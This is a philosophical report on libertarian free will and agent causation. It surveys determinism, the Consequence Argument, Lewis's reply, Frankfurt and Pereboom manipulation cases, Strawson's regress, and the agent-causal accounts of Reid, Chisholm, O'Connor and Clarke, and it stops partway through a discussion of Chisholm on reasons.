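# Agent Causation and Libertarian Free Will: The Arguments and the Burden of Proof

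## The question, the positions and the terms

Free will is the control over one's choices that a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame for them. Western philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this control consists of and whether anyone has it. Much of the modern debate is about determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Libertarians believe that people have free will and that nobody would have it if determinism were true. This view is unrelated to political libertarianism. Some libertarians also believe that the person, and not only events inside the person, causes a free choice. Philosophers call this agent causation.

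Suppose a friend asks Alice an awkward question, and she must decide whether to lie or tell the truth. The truth would hurt him, but the lie might be discovered. She thinks for a minute, then lies. Was it up to Alice what she said, and does she deserve blame for it? The basic case comes from Peter van Inwagen, and Lara Buchak gives a plain version in *Free Acts and Chance*.

### Determinism, prediction and fate

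The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the claim that a complete description of the world at any moment, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails every truth about later moments. If determinism is true, the state of the world ten million years ago and the laws of nature allow only one outcome of Alice's minute of thought, which is that she lies.

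Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, illustrates determinism by imagining that God rolls history back to an earlier point and lets it run forward again with no further miracles. If determinism is true, every replay is the same in every detail, so Alice lies every time. If she tells the truth in even one replay, determinism is false. Van Inwagen also pictures time as a road that seems to Alice to fork, with one branch for lying and one for telling the truth. In a deterministic world, a small gap separates one of the branches from the road, and she could cross it only if the laws of nature were violated.

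Whether determinism is true is a matter for science to find out, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* entry, because it is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. It could be false because the laws are probabilistic and give only the chances of what comes next, or because the laws do not fully govern some things in the world. The difference matters later in this report because some critics think agent causation needs a gap in the laws and that chance alone would not help it. A fallback position, "near determinism", holds that particles behave in a chancy way while large objects, including human bodies, still follow deterministic laws. Near determinism would trouble a libertarian about as much as full determinism.

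People often confuse determinism with predictability. Alice's friend may know her well enough to predict correctly that she will lie, but that would not show that anything determined her to lie. Our failure to predict people doesn't count against determinism either. In a deterministic world, a being who knew the whole state of the world and all the laws, and who could do the calculations, could predict Alice's answer infallibly, but no human being is anywhere near that position.

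Fate is a separate idea with several senses. In the popular sense, a fated outcome arrives whatever anyone does, so the friend will end up deceived even if Alice resolves to be honest. Determinism does not imply this. Alice's thinking is one of the causes of her answer, and if she had thought differently she might well have answered differently, although in a deterministic world she was never going to think differently. The ancient Stoics, who believed in a fate made of causes and effects, relied on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) entry explains that one of them, Chrysippus, held that an action is up to you when it comes about through your own choice and your own view of the options, with no outside force compelling you.

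Other kinds of fatalism don't depend on causes. A logical fatalist argues that it was already true yesterday that Alice would lie today, so she could not have done anything else. A theological fatalist draws the same conclusion from God's knowing in advance that she would lie. These arguments have their own literature, and from here on "determinism" means causal determinism.

### Two meanings of "free will"

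When van Inwagen came to philosophy in the 1960s, teachers introduced free will by saying that a person does something freely if she does it and could have done otherwise. On this definition, Alice lied freely if she lied and could have told the truth. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) recommends "was able to" instead, because "could have" is ambiguous. "You could have ended my career" may mean that you talked carelessly to the press and I was lucky, or that you had the power to ruin me and held back. Similarly, "Alice could have told the truth" might mean only that the truth could have slipped out, but she lied freely only if telling the truth was in her power.

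Many philosophers now use "free will" for whatever control a person needs in order to be morally responsible, a practice that Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023) describe as widespread in *A Companion to Free Will*. The relevant kind of responsibility is backward-looking and is called "basic desert". If Alice is to blame for lying in this sense, she deserves the blame because of what she did, whether or not blaming her would make her more honest in future. Responsibility requires more than control, since someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith may have as much control as Alice and still not deserve blame for lying.

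The change of definition goes back to 1969, when Harry Frankfurt published examples meant to show that a person can be responsible for an action even though she could not have done otherwise. If he is right, a definition in terms of the ability to do otherwise identifies the wrong thing. Even if he is wrong, a neutral definition lets the two sides argue about whether responsibility requires that ability. The control sense is therefore safer for comparing rival positions, with the ability to do otherwise as one candidate for what the control consists in.

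The choice of definition can change which camp a philosopher belongs to. John Martin Fischer thinks determinism would rule out free will but not moral responsibility, because responsibility takes a weaker kind of control. On the 1960s definition, Fischer is therefore an incompatibilist, someone who thinks free will cannot exist in a deterministic world. On the control definition, he is a compatibilist. Van Inwagen thinks "free will" no longer has one meaning and that there is no concept behind the phrase to get right or wrong, so he restates the problem without it. Applied to Alice, his version consists of roughly these two questions. If determinism is true, is it possible that Alice was both able to lie and able to tell the truth? And if anyone deciding between two courses of action is always unable to take at least one of them, has anything ever been anyone's fault? These questions are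 worth returning to whenever a dispute starts to look verbal.

Two related ideas are not in dispute. The first is acting without being threatened, which is what people mean when they say that Sally signed a contract "of her own free will". Alice clearly lied of her own free will in that sense. The second is the ability to carry out a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who decides to walk her dog without knowing that a blizzard has blocked her front door. Her choice may be free even though she cannot carry it out.

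### The rival positions

In 1884, William James sorted philosophers by whether they thought determinism was true and whether they thought people were free. He called determinists who denied free will "hard" and those who accepted it "soft". According to Campbell and colleagues, attention shifted between about 1965 and 1985 to the more abstract question of whether free will and determinism are compatible. The main positions today are easiest to understand as combinations of answers to that question and to the question of whether people have free will. The last column shows what each combination implies about whether determinism is true.

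| Position | Is free will compatible with determinism? | Do we have free will? | Is determinism true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes | Usually yes | Either |
| Libertarianism | No | Yes | No |
| Hard determinism | No | No | Yes |
| Hard incompatibilism | No | Probably not | Either |

The top row includes "usually" because compatibilism is only a claim about what is possible. A compatibilist thinks that Alice could be free even if the distant past and the laws of nature settled that she would lie. She might still be unfree for another reason, such as being a compulsive liar or having been brainwashed. Incompatibilism is also a claim about possibility, so libertarians and hard determinists can both accept it while disagreeing about whether determinism is true and whether anyone has free will.

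Derk Pereboom defends hard incompatibilism, the least familiar of these positions. He argues that if determinism is true, causes beyond Alice's control settle what she does, and that if determinism is false because her choice is a chancy event, she still lacks the control she would need to deserve blame. Only agent causation would give her that control, and he thinks the evidence is against anyone having that power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 2001 book as a defence of hard determinism, which is misleading because his case does not depend on determinism being true.

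Galen Strawson and others give the same two negative answers as Pereboom, but for a stronger reason. They hold that free will of the kind at issue is impossible, whatever the laws of nature are. This position is usually called pessimism or impossibilism.

### Three libertarian accounts

Libertarians must do more than deny determinism. Buchak illustrates why with a coin toss. If the toss settles at the last moment what an agent does, the past did not determine her act, but the act is no more up to her than if the past had determined it. Libertarians disagree about what else free will requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* entry divides their answers into three groups.

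Event-causal libertarians say that events in Alice, such as her noticing how much the truth would hurt, cause her choice without making it inevitable. Robert Kane's version is the most widely discussed, although Kane now rejects the label.

Agent-causal libertarians say that Alice herself causes her choice, and that her causing it does not consist in any events causing it. On this view Alice is a substance, meaning a thing that lasts through time and undergoes changes. Thomas Reid defended a view of this kind in the eighteenth century, and Timothy O'Connor has done so in recent decades.

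Non-causal libertarians say that Alice's free choice need not have any cause. Carl Ginet, one of the view's main defenders, distinguishes basic actions by how they seem to the person doing them, as if she were directly making them happen.

### Coherent, possible and true

Someone who defends one of these accounts may be trying to show that it is coherent, possible or true, and mixing up these aims causes much confusion. An account is coherent if one can state it without contradiction and understand what it would be for it to hold. It is possible if things could be that way, and true if they are that way. A story about warp drives is coherent enough for television audiences to follow, but van Inwagen uses warp drives as an example of something physically impossible, that is, ruled out by the laws of nature.

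For agent causation, the question of coherence is whether it makes sense to say that Alice caused her choice and that this did not consist in some event in Alice causing it. Van Inwagen says he does not understand the idea, but adds that this is no argument against it, because "curved space" would also sound like nonsense to anyone who did not know the physics that gives it a use. Bafflement is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. A proof of contradiction would end the discussion, since nothing contradictory is possible. Van Inwagen takes seriously the thought that the concept of free will itself might be contradictory. If free will is incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism, it cannot exist.

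Agent causation may be possible for some beings but not others. Perhaps a god could be an agent cause while a creature made of ordinary matter, under laws like ours, could not. Pereboom's position depends on this distinction. He is sympathetic to the agent-causal account of what free will would be, so he does not say that free will is impossible for every conceivable being. He objects that human beings, on the evidence, are not agent causes.

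A libertarian who rebuts the charge that agent causation is incoherent has not yet given a reason to believe that Alice was the agent cause of her lie. Conversely, a brain scan or a law of physics might show that people are not agent causes without showing that the idea is confused. The Stanford entry on libertarian theories treats these questions separately. It first considers whether each theory would be an adequate account of free will, then whether there is reason to think that anyone meets its requirements, and it concludes that the second question is open.

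The report begins with conceptual arguments about determinism, agent causation and luck, because they bear mostly on whether libertarianism is coherent and could be true. Physics and the brain experiments bear mostly on whether it is true, as do the experience of choosing, surveys of ordinary judgement, and arguments about what reasoning and responsibility presuppose. The burden of proof comes after these, since it is hard to say which side still needs to give the other an argument before seeing what each has shown.

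## Arguments that determinism rules out free will

Libertarians and hard determinists agree that nobody would have free will in a deterministic world. One kind of argument for this is that if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that Alice would lie to her friend, she was never able to answer differently. Another is that if her lie goes back to causes that existed before she was born, she is not its source in the way that blame requires. Several philosophers accept the second kind of argument but think that free will doesn't require the ability to act differently.

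### The Consequence Argument

The best-known argument about options is van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. He thought of it in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers believed free will and determinism were compatible. In *Thinking about Free Will*, he recalls that he then had great trouble publishing it because journal referees were sure its conclusion was false.

In words, the argument goes like this. Suppose determinism is true. Then the state of the world before there were any people, together with the laws of nature, entails that Alice lies today. Nobody has ever had a choice about that past state or about the laws. So nobody, Alice included, has ever had a choice about whether she lies. The same reasoning applies to anything else anyone does.

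To make the logic explicit, van Inwagen introduced an operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. He proposed two rules for it:

- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about whether triangles have three sides.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(if p then q), infer Nq. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

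Let H describe the state of the world in the remote past, L state all the laws of nature, and P be the truth that Alice lies. The box □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if ... then".

1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism implies about Alice's lie.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is line 1 in an equivalent form.
3. N(H → (L → P)). From line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
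5. N(L → P). From lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. From lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

Beta separates this argument from a well-known fallacy. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But even if it is true that it will rain, it doesn't follow that tomorrow's rain is necessary. Van Inwagen avoids this mistake by applying N to the premises about the past and the laws as well as to the conditional. His argument still depends on Beta being valid, and for a long time he supported Beta mainly with examples like the exploding sun.

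### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. They first showed that Alpha and Beta together yield a rule called agglomeration, which allows us to infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. The conditional "if p, then if q, then p and q" is a logical truth, so Alpha lets us put N in front of it. Applying Beta twice, first with Np and then with Nq, gives N(p & q).

Suppose a fair coin is lying on the table and someone could have tossed it but nobody did. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. Nobody can choose to make the coin land heads or choose to make it land tails, so Np and Nq both hold. But someone did have a choice about whether p and q are both true, because tossing the coin would have made one of them false. So agglomeration fails, and since Alpha looks secure, we should reject Beta.

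Van Inwagen accepted this and changed what N means. On the new definition, a proposition is "untouchable" if it is true and nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the proposition might be false. This resolves the coin case, since the coin might have landed heads if someone had tossed it, and so "the coin does not land heads" was never untouchable.

Van Inwagen became less confident about Beta's replacement because he had been wrong about Beta. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, argues that this doubt is unnecessary because the revised rule follows from the standard logic of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. Roughly, an untouchable truth is one that would still be true whatever anyone did, among the things they are able to do. If p and "if p then q" would both still be true whatever Alice did, then q would be too.

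The original rule, Beta, may have been sounder than it looked. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) points out that the coin case is a counterexample only on a certain reading of "no choice about", and only if there is no fact about which way the untossed coin would have landed. Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, on which either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" must be true.

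Either way, a compatibilist now does better to question the argument's premises than its logic. The repair may have made the premises easier to question. People readily grant that nobody has a choice, in the everyday sense, about the laws of nature, but "untouchable" is a technical term, and it is less obvious that the laws are untouchable.

### Lewis's reply

David Lewis explained in 1981, in reply to an earlier version of the argument, how a compatibilist should think about the laws. Suppose determinism is true and Alice lied, but she was still able to tell the truth. The actual past and the actual laws together allow only the lie, so if she had told the truth, either the laws or the whole of history back to the Big Bang would have been different.

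Lewis held that if Alice had told the truth, the laws would have been different. The past would have been exactly the same until shortly before her decision. Then a small event that our laws rule out would have occurred, perhaps in her brain, and led to her honest answer.

Lewis thought this does not give Alice power over the laws of nature, though it sounds as if it does. She would have an incredible ability if she could do something that itself broke a law or caused a law to be broken, such as throwing a stone faster than light. But if she told the truth, the law-breaking event would come before her answer and help to cause it, so nothing she did would break a law. The compatibilist has to accept only that Alice is able to act in such a way that a law would have been false.

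Which line of the formal argument Lewis's reply rejects depends on how one reads N. On the first reading, Np means that nobody can do anything such that p would be false if they did it. As Šuster explains in *Arguing about Free Will*, the laws are then not beyond our choice in Lewis's view, so premise NL is false. On the second reading, Np means that nobody can do anything that would break or cause a breach of p. NH and NL are then both true, but Alice can still make it false that she lies, so Beta must be invalid. Van Inwagen's repair and Hausmann's proof concern the first reading, so they don't affect Lewis's reply.

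Van Inwagen objects that Lewis gives ordinary people the ability to perform miracles. Graham (2017), reviewing van Inwagen's *Thinking about Free Will*, defends Lewis with an everyday example. A woman has a button in front of her and no desire to press it. She says that she could have pressed it and that, if she had, she would have wanted to, since otherwise she would have had no reason to. So she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly different, yet nobody would describe her as able to change the past. Graham thinks the parallel claim about the laws of nature should trouble us no more than this one.

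Van Inwagen would deny that the woman could have pressed the button. He holds that a person who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason to do another is unable to do the other, and he accepts that free choices are therefore rare. I suspect most people would side with Graham about the button. The step to the laws is harder, though, because if determinism is false, she might have come to want to press it without any law being different. So her case isn't an example of what Lewis needs.

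*Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* raises a different worry. It accepts that Lewis can answer the charge about miracles, but argues that his account of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we can perform them. The suggested solution is a broadly conditional account of ability. On the simplest such account, Alice was able to tell the truth if she would have told it had she tried. Incompatibilists usually reply that someone with a paralysing fear of snakes might touch one if she tried, and yet be unable to try. Lewis later sketched another account, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle present in *Nihil Obstat*. On this account, a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it, meaning nothing that would robustly prevent it.

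The remaining disagreement is about ability itself. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, now states the argument in terms of possible worlds, complete ways that things could have been. He assumes that if someone is able to do something, any world that might have been actual had they done it has our laws and shares at least one momentary state with our world. If determinism is true, only our world meets both conditions, so nobody is able to do anything they don't do. He defends the assumption about shared states with Carl Ginet's idea that our freedom is freedom to add to the past as it actually was. He doesn't expect to convert anyone who rejects it, and wants only to explain why some incompatibilists find it self-evident.

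Several compatibilists, including Lewis, have complained that premises like these assume what the incompatibilist has to prove. *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* (2013) replies that an argument begs the question only if its proponent has no reason for the premise that is independent of the conclusion, and that there is such a reason for holding the past fixed, given that the laws are fixed. This seems a fair defence of someone who offers the argument in good faith. But the paper assumes that the laws are fixed, which Lewis denies. So the Consequence Argument gives people who already think that both the past and the laws limit what we can do a good reason to be incompatibilists, but it does not force Lewis into absurdity.

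### Frankfurt's cases

Even if the argument works and Alice could not have told the truth, she might still deserve blame for lying if Frankfurt's 1969 examples are sound. In the original example, Jones must decide what to do, say whether to lie or resign. Black wants him to lie and can control his brain. Black will step in if Jones is about to decide on anything else, but he never needs to, because Jones thinks it over and lies for his own reasons. Jones seems just as blameworthy as he would be without Black, yet with Black there, it seems that he couldn't have done otherwise.

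One objection is that Black never takes away Jones's ability to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that having the power to remove an ability is different from using that power. On this view, Jones is in constant danger of losing an ability that he still has. Many incompatibilists also argue that something is still up to Jones, if only whether he starts to lean towards resigning and so forces Black to act. Frankfurt's defenders call this a "flicker of freedom" and say that it is too slight to explain why Jones is to blame. They have also built more complicated cases to remove it, and the dispute continues.

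Van Inwagen notes that the example, even if it works, counts only against the principle that responsibility for an act requires the ability to avoid that act. It does not follow that someone could be responsible for things without ever having been able to do otherwise. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow could not avoid the collision once the pedestrian appeared, but he could have avoided driving drunk. That is why we blame him and not a sober driver who had no time to swerve.

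The example also does not show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. Black does nothing, so he does not help cause Jones's lie. If determinism is true, events from before Jones's birth do help cause it, and they settle what he decides. Incompatibilists who are persuaded by Frankfurt therefore argue that responsibility depends on where an action comes from. They say we are responsible only if we are the ultimate source of at least some of our choices, and that nobody is the ultimate source of anything in a deterministic world. Compatibilists reject this requirement and think it is enough that an action comes from the person's own reasons and character in the right way.

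### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom tries to show that this isn't enough. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. The murder comes from his character without constraint, he wants to be moved by the desires that move him, he can respond to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the cases as follows.

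1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he decides to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene afterwards. His selfish reasons determine the murder.
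3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way, with the same result.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between Cases 1 and 2 could explain why Plum would be responsible in the second but not the first, and likewise for Cases 2 and 3, and Cases 3 and 4. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, and that neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. He says the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does. Pereboom argues that it doesn't matter that other people control Plum in Case 1, because Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had come together by chance did the same thing to him.

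Compatibilists who give a "soft-line" reply say that there is a relevant difference somewhere between Case 1 and Case 4. Buckareff argues that Plum isn't acting intentionally in Case 1. He compares it with a case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and then decides to produce the matching movements in his body. The movements fit the man's intentions, but the neurophysiologist settles whether they happen. In Case 4, no one else's decision determines whether Plum carries out his intentions, so determinism doesn't rule out intentional action.

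The comparison is imperfect because Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between the intention and the movement, while Pereboom's scientists act before Plum deliberates and decides. If Buckareff is right anyway, Pereboom can't use Case 1, but he could try to start from Case 2, where no one interferes while Plum deliberates.

Alfred Mele's story of Ernie makes the soft line even harder to defend. A goddess, Diana, knows the whole state of the universe and its deterministic laws. She uses this knowledge to create a zygote that will grow into a thoughtful and self-controlled adult, Ernie, who thirty years later will decide to do what she wants done. She doesn't intervene again. Oisin Deery and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2017 that theories of causation can distinguish Ernie from an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and Hannah Tierney and David Glick replied in 2020 that they can't.

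The "hard-line" reply, which Michael McKenna defends, is that the cases do not differ in any relevant way and Plum is responsible in all of them. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man who kills for selfish reasons. If he is responsible there, and nothing relevant changes as we work back to Case 1, then he is responsible in Case 1 too. Someone can reason in the same way about Ernie. If Ernie has an exact duplicate, Bert, who came into the world normally, it is unclear why we should infer that Bert is unfree because Ernie is, rather than that Ernie is free because Bert is.

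Compatibilists who give this reply have to blame Plum, even though other people arranged his decision by pressing a button. How serious a problem that is depends on how strongly one first felt that Plum was not to blame, and Pereboom's argument relies heavily on that reaction. I think the manipulation cases do count against compatibilism, since few compatibilists would have said beforehand that Plum is to blame in Case 1. But anyone more certain that ordinary people are responsible than that Plum isn't can rationally argue in reverse, from ordinary people's responsibility to Plum's.

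### Strawson's regress

In 1924 Clarence Darrow, defending the murderers Leopold and Loeb, pleaded that one of them had inherited his nature and his upbringing and "did not make himself". Galen Strawson has turned this thought into an argument that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of how you are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for how you are, at least in the respects that led to the action.
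3. To be responsible for that, you must have chosen, for reasons, to be that way.
4. But you made that choice because of how you were then, so you must have been responsible for that as well, and so on without end.

Ultimate responsibility would require an infinite series of choices about what to be like, which nobody can have made, so nobody is ultimately responsible. This argument doesn't assume determinism. If some of Alice's character traits are the result of chance, she is no more responsible for them than if her genes had determined them. So the argument doesn't give hard determinists a reason to think that determinism in particular rules out responsibility, and it is as much a problem for libertarians as for anyone else.

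Libertarians usually reject step 2. They agree that nobody makes herself from scratch, but they deny that responsibility requires it. Kane requires only that people be the ultimate source of some choices, which he calls "self-forming", and that these choices help shape the character they later act from. Roderick Chisholm, who defended agent causation in the 1960s, held that a person who acts freely causes things to happen without anything causing her to do so. On this view, Alice didn't choose to care about her friend's feelings or to dislike being caught. These concerns gave her reasons for both answers, but she can be to blame for the one she gave because she, not her concerns, determined which it would be.

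Strawson can ask why Alice chose to lie. If she did so because of how she was, the regress starts again. If nothing about her explains the choice, it is hard to see why the lie reflects badly on her. Kane can reply that her reasons caused the choice without determining it, but those reasons have causes of their own, so it isn't clear that she is the ultimate source of the choice. An agent-causal libertarian says instead that Alice herself causes the choice, and that she isn't the sort of thing that events cause.

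## What agent causation is, and objections to the idea

That answer to Strawson works only if Alice can cause something without any event in Alice causing it. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, arguing against David Hume in 1788, thought that people do this whenever they act freely. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, Reid defined the liberty of a moral agent as "a power over the determinations of his own will". On his view, a person acts freely if she had the power to will what she did and the power not to will it, but not if her willing it was the necessary consequence of something involuntary.

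In a passage quoted in Buckareff's *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*, Reid reserves the word "cause" for a being that produces a change by its active power, which he defines as "a quality in the cause, which enables it to produce the effect". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* entry, agents in his sense must have will and understanding, and it is up to them whether they produce an action or refrain from it. So a spark is not, properly speaking, the cause of a fire, but Alice is the cause of her lie. Clarke and Reed point out in *Free Will and Agential Powers* that Locke and Hume also described free will in terms of powers, though their accounts were very different. In Reid's account, the power belongs to the person, and nothing makes her use it one way or the other.

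### The staff, the hand and the man

Roderick Chisholm brought agent causation back into the modern debate with *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), a lecture he gave at the University of Kansas. He considers a man who shoots another man. If the shooter is responsible, there was a moment when he could have fired and could also have refrained. Chisholm concludes that no event outside the shooter's power caused the shot. The shot would not have been up to him if someone had forced his finger onto the trigger or hypnotised him. It would be no more up to him if his own beliefs and desires caused it, unless he was responsible for having them. Chisholm argues that a weak-willed man overcome by a flood of desire is no more responsible than a badly built dam that could not have held against a flood.

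Saying that the shot had no cause doesn't help, because then nobody would be responsible for it. At least one event in the act must therefore have a cause that isn't an event, and the only candidate Chisholm sees is the man himself. He illustrates this with Aristotle's example of a man who moves a stone with a staff. The motion of the man's hand causes the motion of the staff, which causes the motion of the stone, and muscle and brain events come earlier in the chain. Chisholm uses the medieval term "transeunt" for this causing of one event by another. Somewhere in the chain, presumably in the brain, the man also causes an event that no other event causes. Chisholm calls this "immanent" causation. When Alice lies, a brain event sets off the muscles that move her lips, and Alice causes the brain event.

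This may sound odd, because Alice does nothing to her brain and might not even know that she has one. Chisholm replies by distinguishing doing something from making something happen. Someone who picks up a staff also makes the air move and a shadow shift, perhaps without realizing it. Alice could make something happen in her brain in the same way.

Chisholm finds it harder to explain what it is for an agent to cause something. Nothing that happens in Alice causes the brain event, and the event would look the same if it had simply occurred. He answers that Alice caused it in one case and not in the other. Of the agent in his own example, he writes that "there was nothing that he did to cause it". He thinks that everyone who believes in causes is in the same position. If we ask how causing an event differs from merely coming before it, we can only say that in one case the earlier event was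 the cause.

Alice's case seems different from the spark's. If we take away the spark and keep everything else, there is usually no fire, so we learn something about what the spark contributed. The same test doesn't work for Alice. Without her there would have been no lie, but no honest answer either, and she is just as present when a twitch moves her mouth as when she speaks. Comparing what happens with and without her therefore doesn't reveal whether she caused an event or was merely the place where it happened.

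This doesn't show that agent causation is contradictory, since a defender can say that an agent's causing something is a basic fact that can't be analyzed further. But it helps explain why P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, complained in 1962 of "obscure and panicky metaphysics", and why John Searle thought it "bad English" to speak of the agent as a cause. Even Richard Taylor, who defended agent causation, found it strange.

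### O'Connor's account

For Chisholm, the act is the first event that the agent causes. Timothy O'Connor instead takes the act to be the agent's causing of that event, as Murray explains in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*. The event is her coming to have an intention. So, strictly, Alice's decision to lie is her causing of an intention to lie, not something she causes.

O'Connor explains this capacity by distinguishing two ways a property can give its owner a power. A stone's weight gives it the power to crush an egg, and if someone drops the stone on the egg, the egg must break. The properties that allow Alice to decide make it possible for her to bring about an effect for a purpose, but they don't necessitate any effect.

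In his later work, O'Connor describes the agent's power as a propensity, a tendency with a certain strength, which her reasons shape. Buckareff quotes a passage in which every intention the agent could cause at a given time has a definite probability, always above zero and below one. The probabilities change as influences inside and outside the agent affect her. Suppose that while her friend waits, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of causing an intention to lie. Then she notices how hopeful he looks, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. On O'Connor's view, noticing this makes her more likely to produce the intention, but if the intention comes, she alone produces it.

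### Clarke's account

Randolph Clarke worked out a version of the theory in which the agent's reasons are causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Leo, who, like Alice, must choose whether to lie or tell the truth.

Alice recognises reasons for each answer and intends to make up her mind now. There is some chance that her recognising the reasons for lying will cause a decision to lie, and some chance that her recognising the reasons for honesty will cause a decision to tell the truth. Event-causal libertarians would accept all of this. Clarke adds that, as a matter of natural law, her reasons will cause a decision in these circumstances only if Alice causes it as well. On this account, when she decides to lie, Alice herself and her recognising the reasons for lying both cause the decision. Her control over which decision she makes consists in both of them causing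 it in the right way.

The law in this account is puzzling. It guarantees that neither Alice nor her reasons cause the decision without the other, but nothing in the account explains why they couldn't. If the reasons already have some chance of causing the decision, one may also wonder what Alice adds. Clarke would answer that she originates the decision, which no event can do for her. Philosophers still dispute whether the two kinds of causation can combine in this way.

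### Why did she lie just then?

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad objected that a person, unlike an event, does not happen at a particular time. Alice existed long before her friend asked his question and will exist long afterwards. If Alice, and not some change in Alice, caused her intention to lie, then the whole cause was present long before the intention, and it is unclear why the intention arose when it did. O'Connor, in *Agent-Causal Theories of Freedom*, lists this as the "Actions Are Datable, Agents Are Not" objection.

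Part of the reply is that agents exist in time, and gain and lose powers. At breakfast, Alice couldn't have formed an intention to lie in answer to a question nobody had asked. On O'Connor's account, the friend's question and Alice's thoughts about it happen at particular times and change how likely she is to cause one intention or another. They explain why she lied during that minute and not earlier in the day. Clarke can say more, because he counts Alice's recognising her reasons, which also happens at a particular time, among the causes of her decision.

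Neither of them can explain why she decided at that second if her chance of deciding had been the same for the previous ten. But the same is true of chancy events in physics. A uranium atom may stay unchanged for a billion years and then decay. Its instability explains the decay, and physicists can calculate the probability of decay in any period, but on the usual understanding nothing explains why it decayed at that moment. If this counts as causation, a cause need not explain exactly when its effect happens.

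Broad could answer that the atom's instability at that moment is at least a state that holds at a particular time, and so the right kind of thing to be a cause. An agent-causalist can say that Alice also had her power at that moment, but has to deny that her having it was the cause. So the objection about timing becomes the more general question of whether a thing, as opposed to its states, can cause anything.

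### Does Alice cause her own causing?

Alice's causing an intention is something that happens, so we can ask what caused it. If Alice did, then she also caused her causing of it, and so on without end. If earlier events did, they seem to be the real source of the lie. If nothing did, her decision has no cause, and Chisholm himself said that nobody is responsible for an act that comes out of the blue.

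O'Connor accepts that nothing causes an agent's causing of an event, and he argues that nothing could. When one event causes another, we can bring about the whole sequence only by bringing about the first event. If a doorbell's ringing makes the cat jump, we cause the sequence by making the bell ring. When a person causes an event, there is no first event to bring about, because a person is not an event.

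He also answers the worry that an uncaused decision would be out of Alice's control. An uncaused twitch is out of her control because she doesn't cause it, but her decision consists in her causing an intention. Causing the intention is how she controls what she does, and she doesn't need a second act to control the first. This seems to be a good reply, because other theories of control stop at a similar point. Compatibilists who think Alice controls her answer because her reasons cause it in the right way don't require the reasons to cause their own causing of it.

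Murray disputes the claim that nothing could cause an agent's causing. Agent-causalists reject the principle that only events can be causes, so it is unclear why they should insist that only events can be effects. Alice's parents, for example, brought her into existence. O'Connor could reply that producing Alice isn't enough to make her decide anything. But lighting a stove can be a cause of water boiling even though someone also has to put the pan on it.

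A difference remains, since lighting the stove is enough to bring about the effect once everything else is in place, whereas producing Alice and arranging her circumstances is never enough to bring about her decision. Murray finds no explanation for this difference except that O'Connor defines the properties that let agents decide as never necessitating an effect. So O'Connor has built the incompatibility of determinism and agent causation into his account rather than shown it. This is a fair criticism of his argument, but it doesn't refute his theory, and in later work with Jonathan Jacobs, he seems simply to treat agents' powers to decide as indeterministic by nature.

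### Acting for reasons

In 1978, Irving Thalberg put the problem about reasons as a dilemma. If Alice had no reason for lying, her lie was capricious, and saying that she agent-caused it doesn't make it less so. If she had a reason, it is hard to see how that reason could explain the lie without being at least part of a sufficient cause of it.

Chisholm believes that an agent can sometimes "rise above his desires". He accepts that this rules out a science of human beings in the strict sense, because no law specifies what someone with given beliefs and desires will do. He still wants motives to matter, and borrows Leibniz's phrase that they "incline without necessitating". His example is an official who would never ask for a bribe but can't bring himself to stop one when he sees $10,000 being left for him behind the garage. Chisholm says the official's motive inclines him without necessitating,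 because he can resist making the bribe happen but can't resist letting it happen.

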